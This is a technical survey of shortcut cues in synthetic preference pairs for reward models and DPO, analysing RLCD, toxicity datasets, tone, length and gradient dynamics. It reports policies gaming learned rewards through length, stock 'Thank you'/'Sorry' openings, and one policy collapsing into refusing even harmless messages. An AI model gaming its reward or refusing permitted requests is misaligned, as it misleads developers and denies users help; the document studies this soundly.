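# Shortcut cues and easily separated pairs in synthetic preference data

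## Reward models, synthetic pairs and the two questions

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train chatbots towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in a book of the same name. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In this step the reward model replaces the human judge, so its mistakes can pass into the chatbot.

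The comparisons come as preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In a synthetic pair, models or rules produce the responses and often the label too. Developers frequently make the two responses differ on purpose, for example by prompting a model to be harmless in one and harmful in the other.

### From pairs to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs the score. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response:

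$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, $m$. Training minimises the average over all pairs of the logistic loss:

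$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

At a margin of 0, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. At a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. Adding 10 to both multiplies every term of the fraction by $e^{10}$, which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

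The same cancellation matters for synthetic pairs. A pair carries information only about how its two responses differ, and the label applies to all the differences together without identifying which one led to the preference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies this loss without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective (high reward, little drift from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and solved for the language model that satisfies it best. Turned around, the solution expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the language model in training gives to response $y$, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to it. The reward for $y$ is then $\beta\log\rho(y)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the margin, which leaves

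$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_c)-\beta\log\rho(y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages drift. In words, a response scores highly if the model has become more likely to produce it than the reference was. The language model serves as its own reward model, and whatever a preference pair can teach a reward model by accident it can teach a DPO-trained model too.

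### Why developers generate pairs

The most obvious reason is that AI labels are cheaper than human labels. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Lambert's figures for 2026 are $1 or more for a piece of human preference data, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and less than a cent for AI feedback.

Those AI prices cover only the judging. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) also counted the cost of writing the responses and still estimated $0.0102 per pair for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. Their low-end estimate for a human pair was $1.30, for labour only. At those rates, their 105,005 synthetic helpfulness pairs cost a little over $1,000, while the same number of human pairs would cost about $136,500.

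Banerjee and colleagues then tested what each budget buys by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. Synthetic pairs delivered most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or even dipped. Human helpfulness data needed $13,000 to compete, and then beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to how the synthetic data was made. A single small model wrote every response and a single judge model labelled every pair, so each extra pair probably added less new information.

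Synthetic pairs also give developers more control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits, and that human safety labels go out of date when the policy changes. Some of their annotators favoured answers to self-harm requests that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to anyone elsewhere. Generated responses can follow a specification instead. For a request that a chatbot should refuse, Mu and colleagues could generate one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. A simpler method, contrastive prompting, asks for a quality in one prompt and its opposite in another, then labels the responses by which prompt produced them.

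Lambert notes that most popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic, and gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic data is "low-noise and high-bias". Human labellers make scattered errors, which tend to average out over many pairs. A generation method introduces the same pattern into many pairs, and a reward model can learn that pattern as readily as any other.

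### What counts as a shortcut cue

The target quality is the property a developer wants the pairs to teach, such as harmlessness. A shortcut cue is any other feature that predicts the label in the training pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) as typical examples.

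That a cue exists in the data does not prove that the trained model relies on it. The obvious check would be to compare average scores, say for polite and rude responses, and it misleads. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give the example of a test set in which the negative responses also have more typos and worse formatting. The averages would then differ by sentiment even if the reward model ignored sentiment completely. They define the effect of an attribute by an intervention instead:

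$$\text{effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $X$ a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of a response that match in everything except the attribute. Applied to a shortcut cue, the test is to change the cue, hold the target quality fixed, and see whether the score moves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use nearly the same criterion for the margin. A chosen response that happens to be longer does no harm if the model's preference survives when the extra length goes. The cue is harmful when a change to the surface alone moves the margin substantially.

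In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran an intervention of this sort on 11 general language models from 2023 and 2024, which were prompted to judge safety rather than trained as reward models. They put an apology in front of a response, changed nothing else, and asked which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, Command R clearly leaned towards the version without the apology, and Command R Plus called nearly every tie correctly. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so apologies do correlate with safety in ordinary data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, agreement with the human labels cannot show whether a judge is detecting safety or apologies.

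### Three responses to one request

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to secretly read his former girlfriend's email, and a developer wants to teach harmlessness in the narrow sense of not helping people do harm.

The chosen response is a calm refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into someone else's account. If you two still have things to settle, a mediator might help."

The rejected response opens with "Dumped, were you? Can't imagine why. Fine, genius, here's how" and then gives a long numbered list of instructions that work.

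A reader can see why the refusal is better. A reward model gets only the two texts and the label, and could fit the label using any row of the table below. The last column describes a third response, not in the training data, that opens with "I'm sorry to hear about the breakup, that sounds hard. Here is how you could go about it" and gives the same instructions.

| Feature | Calm refusal | Insulting help | Polite help |
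|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the break-in (the target quality) | no | yes | yes |
| Says that it will not help | yes | no | no |
| Does what the user asked | no | yes | yes |
| Suggests something else to do | yes | no | no |
| Length | short | long | long |
| Numbered steps | no | yes | yes |
| Contains "I'm sorry" | yes | no | yes |
| Insults the user | no | yes | no |
| Sarcasm and slang | no | yes | no |

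The generator's habits, such as favourite openings or punctuation, would add rows. On the training pair, every row favours the same response. The rows disagree on the polite, harmful response, which matches the refusal on the last three rows and the insulting answer on the others. Rewriting the insulting answer as the polite one is also roughly the intervention described above, because it changes the tone but keeps the harm. If the score rises after this rewrite, the model is using tone.

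In a toy calculation, three different reward models fit the training pair equally well. Suppose a response scores $a$ points for giving no harmful help plus $b$ points for courtesy. The polite refusal scores $a+b$, the insulting harmful answer 0 and a polite harmful answer $b$. A content model with $a=4$ and $b=0$, a tone model with $a=0$ and $b=4$, and a mixed model with $a=b=2$ all have a margin of 4 on the training pair, and so the same loss of 0.018. On a pair of the polite refusal and the polite harmful answer, the margins are 4, 0 and 2, so the tone model gives each response a 50% chance of being better. If the refusal is insulting instead, the tone model's margin falls to −4, and it gives the harmful response a 98% chance of being better.

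In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) write the DPO margin in this form for a simplified class of models, as the sum of a core part that reflects the preference and a spurious part that does not. The loss depends on this sum.

The third response separates tone from harm, but length, numbered steps and the wording of a refusal still correlate with harm across all three responses. Separating them from harm requires other examples, such as a short harmful answer or an innocent request that a chatbot should grant. Whether tone is a shortcut also depends on what the pairs are meant to teach. When Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) generated harmlessness pairs in *RLCD*, they wanted responses that were "socially acceptable, ethical, and/or inoffensive". By that definition, insults are part of what the pairs should teach a model to avoid. The score should then depend somewhat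 on tone, though hardly enough to raise polite help with a break-in to the level of a refusal.

### What makes a pair easy

Researchers call a pair "easy" in at least three senses, and findings about one do not carry over to the others.

In one sense, a pair is easily separated when it has a large quality gap, meaning that people or a separate judge consider the chosen response much better than the rejected one. This gap depends on the two responses and the standard used to compare them, so training a model does not change it.

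A pair's margin depends on the model and changes during training. DPO normally starts from its own reference model, so the margin is at first exactly zero on every pair, including pairs that any reader could rank at a glance.

Pairs can also be separable by a cue unrelated to quality, where a crude rule such as "pick the polite one" gives the right label. This kind of separability is only meaningful across a dataset, because a rule has to work on many pairs to be worth learning.

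The three responses come apart on all of this. The quality column uses the narrow meaning of harmlessness.

| Pair | Quality gap | Does tone separate it? | Margin, content model | Margin, tone model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm refusal over insulting help | large | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Calm refusal over polite help | large | no | 4 | 0 |
| Polite help over insulting help | about zero | yes | 0 | 4 |

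The pair in the middle row is easy for a person to judge but hard for the tone model. The pair in the bottom row teaches almost nothing about harm, yet the tone model separates it with full confidence. A developer who discards pairs with large margins, hoping to keep those of nearly equal quality, may instead keep pairs like the middle one and discard pairs like the bottom one, depending on what the model has learnt so far.

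A result from Liu and colleagues suggests the confusion goes beyond wording. They trained a reward model with the plain logistic loss on human-labelled pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. The model ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly and 41.3% of the hard ones. If it had simply been unable to distinguish the responses in the hard pairs, it should have scored near 50% on them. The lower score means something biased it towards the wrong response, and Liu and colleagues suspect surface cues.

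Pairs that developers generate to differ raise two questions. The first is whether a model trained on them learns the target quality or some by-product of how the pairs were made. The second is whether pairs that are easy to tell apart teach less than pairs of nearly equal quality. Yang and colleagues knowingly gave up examples close to the boundary between better and worse in return for more accurate labels. The two questions are separate because a dataset could be free of shortcut cues and still be too easy to teach much, or it could be full of pairs of nearly equal quality that a model could rank correctly by length alone.

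## How contrasting pairs are generated and what cues they carry

The best-documented case of contrastive prompting is Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (RLCD), which Yang and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The study is now dated because its pairs came from the 7- and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an early 2023 language model from Meta that had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm. But the prompts, the pairs and some randomly selected examples are public, so anyone can inspect what the method put into the data, and later researchers have retested parts of it.

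### From two prompts to a trained policy

RLCD starts from a conversation that stops where the assistant should reply. Yang and colleagues took slightly over 40,000 conversations each for harmlessness and helpfulness from data released by Anthropic, and added 40,000 story premises for a third task, writing outlines. They made two copies of each conversation and gave each copy a different short description, in brackets after the final word "Assistant". For the request about the former girlfriend's email, one copy might ask for a "law-abiding, ethical response" and the other for an "illegal, unethical response". For harmlessness, they drew at random from 16 pairs of descriptions each time, and for helpfulness they used a single pair. To sharpen the contrast, they also gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description, so the copy that asks for an ethical reply labels the previous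 replies as unethical.

LLaMA then wrote one response to each copy, and the label followed from the prompt, without any person or model reading the responses first.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these pairs as a reward model, which they call a "preference model". They then used it to train another copy of LLaMA-7B, the policy, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). They chose the strength of the penalty for drift and the number of training steps that earned the highest average score from RLCD's own reward model. They used no outside judge until the final evaluation, so the tuning could not reveal whether the reward model had learnt the wrong thing.

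The prompts follow two rules. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two should otherwise match in surface form as closely as possible. The second rule guards against shortcut cues. If the positive prompt were a careful paragraph about ethics and the negative one just "be evil", the responses would probably differ in length and formality as well as in harm, and all of these differences would predict the label. Prompts that differ by only a word or two make such unintended differences less likely. Yang and colleagues found that LLaMA responded to even small hints, and they suggest that the second rule often deserves more attention than the first.

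The rule constrains only the prompts, but the reward model learns from the responses, where one changed word in the prompt can change many features at once. A language model that continues a text after "simulating a very kind person" will probably change its tone along with its ethics. Some descriptions also combine several qualities. For example, three of the 16 harmlessness pairs also contrast helpful with unhelpful. The paired prompts for outlines matched even less closely. One negative prompt called the premise "a bit difficult" and announced an outline on "a slightly different topic".

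### Agreement with human labels

Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from the Anthropic data. Their baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which LLaMA writes two responses to the same ordinary prompt and then judges which is better. They also trained a separate judge on human labels and checked how often it agreed with the labels of the synthetic pairs. The table gives both agreement rates, in percent.

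| Training pairs | Reward model and human labels: harmlessness | Reward model and human labels: helpfulness | Pair labels and separate judge: harmlessness | Pair labels and separate judge: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4 | 64.4 | 54 | 68 |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9 | 66.7 | 60 | 74 |
| AI-labelled, 7B | 35.6 | 60.6 | 44 | 56 |
| AI-labelled, 30B | 45.7 | 66.2 | 46 | 66 |

On harmlessness, the RLCD reward models did little better than chance. If each figure is based on 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so 52.4% is only just distinguishable from 50%. On helpfulness, they did clearly better than chance, but with 30B data, the reward models trained on AI-labelled pairs did almost as well.

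The last two columns suggest that label noise is one reason, since the separate judge agreed with only 54% of the 7B harmlessness labels. Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic data is "low-noise" evidently does not hold for pairs from a small base model.

A simplified model in the RLCD appendix helps in reading these numbers. It treats the attribute as a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and lets the prompt shift its mean. If the means under the two prompts are $\Delta$ apart, then

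$$P(\text{label correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yang and colleagues work through the case $\Delta=3$, in which 98% of the labels would be right. Working backwards from 54% gives a $\Delta$ of only about 0.14, and the best figure in the table, 74%, gives 0.91. The judge makes mistakes of its own, which pull its agreement towards 50%, so the true differences are probably larger. Still, the prompts seem to have moved harmlessness much less than the word "contrastive" suggests. If the same prompts happened to move politeness by one standard deviation, the rule "pick the polite one" would give the right label 76% of the time and would fit the training pairs better than harmlessness did.

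The AI-labelled models did worse than chance on harmlessness. Reversing every verdict of the 7B model would have given 64.4% agreement, the best harmlessness result in the table, so that model had learnt something about how people judge harm but applied it in reverse. Yang and colleagues suggest this may happen because a small model asked which response is "less harmful" reacts to the word "harmful" and picks the worse one.

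Human raters nevertheless preferred the RLCD policies. They compared 200 pairs of answers per match-up, on a scale where two equally good answers get 4.5 each. On harmlessness, the 7B version of RLCD scored 5.44 against 3.56 for the original LLaMA and 5.62 against 3.38 for the policy trained with AI labels. On the helpfulness prompts, it scored 6.52 to 2.48 against LLaMA and 5.88 to 3.12 against the AI-label policy. With 30B data, its lead over the AI-label policy shrank to 4.71 against 4.29 on harmlessness and nearly disappeared on helpfulness.

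PPO can improve a policy even with a reward model that scores near chance on human-labelled pairs, because the reward model only has to rank the policy's own answers. Those answers initially come from LLaMA, and a rough ability to detect harm may be enough to move the policy away from the worst of them. The human-labelled pairs contain responses from other models and may require finer distinctions. Yang and colleagues point out that human labels also contain errors.

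A better policy is weak evidence that the reward model learnt harmlessness. The AI-labelled reward model at 30B agreed with people less often than chance, yet the policy trained with it averaged 0.98 from the separate judge, up from 0.26 for the original LLaMA. Context distillation, another baseline, fine-tunes LLaMA on the positive responses alone, without a reward model. People rated it about as harmless as 7B RLCD (4.49 against 4.51), although GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 69.7% of comparisons. Much of the gain may therefore come from moving towards the manner of the positive responses, and rewarding any cue that marks those responses would have the same effect.

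The low agreement could mean that the reward model learnt a shortcut, or that it learnt a noisy version of the intended preference. Distinguishing the two would require changing one feature at a time, and Yang and colleagues report no such test.

### Later tests of RLCD

Length is the one cue in RLCD's data that other researchers have examined closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the released helpfulness pairs. It ranked 80% of evaluation pairs correctly, but its scores also correlated with length, with an average correlation of 0.67 across sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The chosen response is longer in 63.1% of the pairs, so length alone cannot explain the 80% accuracy.

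Singhal and colleagues found that the average answer grew from 59 to 94 tokens after PPO. When they compared answers of similar length, only about 27% of the increase in reward remained. They then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, up to a target. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons, against 63% for the policy trained with the learned reward. The judges were language models that simulate human raters. They may rate long answers higher, but that cannot fully explain these wins, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 52% of the time.

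Singhal and colleagues discarded RLCD pairs until chosen responses were shorter than rejected ones as often as they were longer, but the correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The same step brought the correlation slightly below zero on two other datasets, one with human labels and one ranked by upvotes. Some other feature of the RLCD pairs apparently correlates with length, and nobody seems to have identified it.

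Whether length counts as a shortcut here depends partly on the definition. Yang and colleagues saw the same growth in their own 7B policy, which averaged 118 tokens on helpfulness prompts, compared with 79 for the original LLaMA. They took it as a sign of success because fuller answers are often more helpful. That is fair for a question about Thomas Edison's inventions, but rewarding length by itself would also reward padding.

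In a second retest, *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated RLCD-style pairs with a much stronger model, Google's PaLM 2-L, and used them to train four small reward models on each of three datasets. In all 12 combinations, the reward model was 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate with these pairs than with AI-labelled ones. The pairs were still not as good as human-labelled data. On a summarization dataset, for instance, the smallest Gemini model reached 70.7% with RLCD pairs, 68.8% with AI-labelled pairs and 74.6% with human-labelled pairs. The advantage over AI labelling thus holds with a better generator, at least for question answering, general chat and summaries, but none of the three datasets covers harmlessness, where the original agreement was weakest.

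### Corrupting, rewriting and working from a criterion

RLCD produces its two responses independently, but Shen and colleagues' own method derives one response from the other. A model answers the prompt normally, then receives its own answer with an instruction to make it better or worse in specified respects. In one example, the model rewrites a summary of a forum post to make its coverage and accuracy worse.

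Their argument for this is about how far synthetic pairs depart from ordinary ones. Training on RLCD pairs amounts to training on ordinary pairs in which each pair carries a weight of roughly

$$w=\frac{P(y_c\mid x,I_+)\,P(y_r\mid x,I_-)}{P(y_c\mid x)\,P(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $I_+$ and $I_-$ are the positive and negative instructions. A weight of 1 means that the contrasting prompts produce the pair exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. A weight far above 1 marks a pair that hardly ever occurs without the special instructions, and by-products of those instructions would show up in just such pairs. When only the second response has an unusual origin, the first one cancels and the weight becomes

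$$w=\frac{P(y_2\mid x,y_1,l,I)}{P(y_2\mid x)}$$

with $l$ for the intended label and $I$ for the editing instruction. Shen and colleagues found that the median weight was indeed closer to 1 with their method. The benefit was modest, however. With synthetic data alone, their pairs beat RLCD's in seven of the 12 comparisons, lost in four and tied in one.

Deliberately corrupting a response leaves traces of the edit. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, cites several studies in which reward models trained on planted errors generalised badly because they learnt the regular differences between edited and original responses. The model's developers instead sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and had other models check which were correct.

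Labels are reliable when the rejected response is obviously damaged. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The scores matched the labels more often in a dataset of code pairs, and they suspect that plain signs such as syntax errors or missing features explain the higher agreement. A reward model could learn to rely on the same signs and miss a program that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing.

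*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a subtler kind of corruption, used for a family of reasoning models to avoid pairs that the reward model could separate too easily. One model rewrites the prompt so that it is slightly off-topic, and a strong model answers the altered version. That answer is fluent and competent but does not fit the original prompt, and it serves as the rejected response. The chosen response comes from a weaker model. The remaining cue is the drift in topic, which is a real fault but only one of the many that an answer can have.

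Rewriting can also produce a pair by correcting a flawed answer. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) does this for prompts with several checkable requirements. It collects answers that satisfy at least half of the requirements but not all, and has the model correct them. The corrected answers may be longer or carry the reviser's habits. To partly remedy this, a second model tries to write a prompt that the flawed answer does satisfy. Under that prompt, the flawed answer is preferred to the corrected one, so features added by correction no longer always mark the chosen answer.

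The rewriting method of Shen and colleagues also has a length bias. On question answering, its chosen responses tended to be longer than its rejected ones, as with RLCD, but its length ratio was closer to that of real pairs.

Attribute-specific generation builds each pair around an explicit criterion. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) presents this as a remedy for conventional pairs, which differ in several respects at once. In its general benchmarks, 20,000 pairs made this way outperformed 35,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. This supports using the pairs as training data, but a benchmark average cannot show whether they differ only in the intended respect. When Shen and colleagues replaced the definitions of specific aspects with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. They also note the drawback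 that whoever writes the instructions has to know all the relevant criteria in advance.

| Recipe | Cues it is liable to leave | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | Length, tone, stock refusals, words from the prompt | Length in RLCD's helpfulness pairs |
| Corrupting a good answer | Visible errors, omissions, drift off topic, traces of editing | Indirect: independent scores agree more with labels on code pairs |
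| Rewriting a flawed answer | Extra length, the reviser's style | Length ratios on one dataset |
| Working from one criterion | The criterion's own vocabulary, exaggeration of the attribute, qualities that come along with it | Apparently none |

### Blatant toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built a dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses differ almost only in profanity. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. The words closest to the direction it found are almost all obscenities. The researchers then gave GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, sentences from Wikipedia to continue. They used its ordinary continuation as the chosen response. To produce the rejected one, they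 used the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity while it wrote.

DPO needed only about 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs before the loss on held-out data stopped improving. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that provoke toxic text. Lee and colleagues also took the model without DPO training and subtracted the probe's direction from its last layer, which lowered the score to 0.245 with a similar loss of fluency. Subtracting this one direction, which mostly represents swearing, therefore achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction. This fits the idea that DPO mainly taught the model to avoid such language, though different mechanisms could produce similar effects. The components that promote toxic words were still there after training but were less active, and Lee and colleagues could reactivate them.

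Toxicity was the target quality, so none of this is a failure in its own setting. It would become a shortcut if a developer used the same pairs to teach harmlessness, since polite instructions for breaking into an email account are harmful but contain no obscenities. Fluency or repetition might also predict the label, because the chosen text comes from GPT-2 taking its most probable word each time and the rejected text comes from GPT-2 under interference. No one appears to have measured this. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) used the same 24,576 pairs to train four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, so any such differences would have been in their training data too.

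RLCD's pairs look different. Yang and colleagues print ten randomly selected harmlessness pairs, five from each generator. None of the ten rejected responses contains an obscenity, and the only vulgar expression is in a chosen response. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how common obscenities are, and there seems to be no count for the full dataset, but the examples show that asking a base model for a "toxic response" did not always produce one.

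### Tone

Yang and colleagues found one tone cue during development. Their early prompts mentioned politeness more often, and the policy soon learnt to open most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. They removed many of those mentions, mainly to make the comparison with the AI-labelled baseline fairer. They thought the polite openings did make responses more harmless, though trivially. Under the narrower definition of harmlessness, the openings are a shortcut, and this episode is the study's closest thing to direct evidence that the reward model had learnt one.

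In the ten printed pairs, the rejected response is often the more polite one. In one, a user wants to spread a damaging accusation about someone. The chosen 30B response tells the user to "stop being a horrible human being", while the rejected one calmly offers "a very effective strategy". Two of the ten rejected responses contain an apology, and none of the chosen ones do. A reward model would have had trouble learning to pick the polite response from pairs like these. Some politeness remained in the 7B policy, which opens one printed answer, to a question about its least favourite religion, with "Thank you for sharing this with us".

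Nobody seems to have measured how well tone predicts the labels across the released data. Liu and colleagues' rewriting test covers tone, so it could show whether a reward model trained on that data relies on tone.

### Refusal phrases

When a chatbot declines harmful requests, a reward model may come to value the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse. In RLCD, the evidence for this comes from the trained policy. Yang and colleagues measured the share of three-word sequences in a sample of answers that were distinct. It was 66.4% for the 7B harmlessness policy and 94.7% for the original LLaMA. They attributed the drop to repetitive wording in the policy's refusals, many of which were correct. The training pairs were as varied as usual, at 95.0%, so the repetition arose during training, perhaps because PPO found a few phrases that reliably scored well. The repetition did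 not occur with 30B data.

A more extreme case came from AI-labelled pairs. Yang and colleagues gave the 30B labelling model worked examples that dealt only with harmlessness. The resulting reward model agreed with people on 57.0% of the harmlessness pairs, slightly more than either RLCD model. However, the policy trained with it collapsed into mostly giving variants of "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure how I can help with that", both to a request for insults and to a user who merely mentioned having flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 still judged this policy more harmless than RLCD's in 57.9% of comparisons.

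The same kind of phrase has the opposite meaning in the helpfulness data. Four of the five rejected 30B responses printed there decline or deflect, for instance with "I'm not sure how to help with that". Only a reward model trained on both sets would have to use the request to score such a sentence as good or bad.

### Prompt leakage

Prompt leakage occurs when a response repeats or reveals the hidden instruction that produced it. RLCD's printed examples include a likely case. A user asks how to vandalise someone's mailbox, and the rejected 30B response mentions "your unethical, immoral, illegal desires" and adds "I help you do evil". One of the 16 negative descriptions reads "illegal, unethical, immoral response". Yang and colleagues do not print which description produced which response, so the match could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely because the same three adjectives appear together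 in both. A chosen 7B response shows a different kind of leak. It breaks off for a bracketed remark that begins "The assistant should also do a quick search", as if the model were continuing the bracketed instruction instead of answering.

The rule about matching surface forms cannot prevent this, because the two prompts still have to differ in the words that name the attribute, and those are the words that leak.

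If leaked words such as "illegal" and "unethical" appear mostly in rejected responses, a reward model may also learn to penalize them in honest refusals, which often use these words to explain why a request was refused. No one appears to have published a count of such leaks in RLCD's data. A first estimate would only require searching the released responses for the adjectives in the 16 pairs of descriptions and comparing how often they occur in chosen and rejected responses.

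## Why training picks up whatever separates the pairs

Contrasting prompts can make a chosen and a rejected response differ in a dozen ways, and the logistic loss has no term that favours the target quality over the other differences. The weight each difference gets depends on the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change a pair makes to the model.

### The pull of one pair

Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, such as its length or the amount of harmful help it gives. The score is a weighted sum of the features with weights $w$. Write $\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)$ for the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, so that the margin is $m=w\cdot\Delta\phi$. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)-1$, and the chain rule gives

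$$-\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

Each small step of gradient descent increases the weights of features that favour the chosen response, decreases those of features that favour the rejected one, and doesn't change those of features on which the two responses match. DPO follows the same rule with an extra factor of $\beta$.

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the same for all features. It equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong response, and it scales the pair's update to the weights.

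| Margin | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

At a margin of 5, a pair has about a seventy-fifth of the influence on training that it had at the start, whichever feature raised the margin. If the model has learnt to separate the calm refusal from the insulting answer by tone, further training on that pair will teach it little about harm.

The size of the difference matters too. If a model trains repeatedly on one pair whose responses differ by 1 in quality and by 3 in some cue, and its weights start at zero, the weights on quality and the cue grow in the proportion 1 to 3. Because the cue also differs three times as much, it supplies nine tenths of the margin, although both features predict the label perfectly.

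In a real reward model, the features are the language model's internal representation of the text, which changes during training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) derived the gradient for this case in *When Distance Distracts*. In the layer that outputs the score, the gradient's size is exactly the pull times the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, they derived an upper bound of the same form under a smoothness assumption. They then measured gradients on pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same pull, those whose representations were further apart produced larger updates.

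The reasoning pairs in RewardBench were closest together and had the weakest gradients. The model represents a correct program and a copy with one logical error almost identically, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so that pair tends to produce a stronger update. When Xie and colleagues rescaled the updates to cancel the effect of distance, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by more than 5%, which suggests that the imbalance had been limiting the models' accuracy. They trained on general preference collections, but if a developer mixed pairs from contrasting prompts with subtle pairs, the contrasting pairs would probably dominate the updates in the same way.

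### A noisy quality and a reliable cue

Pairs in a dataset can push the model's weights in opposite directions, and the weights settle where these pushes balance. For example, let $q=+1$ if the chosen response is better and $q=-1$ if the rejected one is. Let $s=+1$ if the chosen response shows more of a shortcut cue, such as politeness, and $s=-1$ if the rejected one does. Suppose $q=+1$ in 70% of pairs and $s=+1$ in 95%, independently of each other. The 30% of pairs with $q=-1$ are label noise. That is a realistic amount for synthetic data, since the separate judge in the RLCD study disagreed with between 26% and 46% of the labels.

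The model's margin is $m=aq+bs$. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies for each kind of pair. If one response is both better and more polite, the odds that it is the chosen one are $0.7\times0.95$ to $0.3\times0.05$. If one is better and the other more polite, the odds for the better one are $0.7\times0.05$ to $0.3\times0.95$. The margins must equal the logarithms of these odds:

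$$a+b=\ln\frac{0.7\times0.95}{0.3\times0.05},\qquad a-b=\ln\frac{0.7\times0.05}{0.3\times0.95}$$

Adding the two equations gives $a=\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, and subtracting them gives $b=\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$.

| Pair | Margin in favour of the better response | Probability the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| The better response has the cue | 3.79 | 98% |
| Neither response has the cue | 0.85 | 70% |
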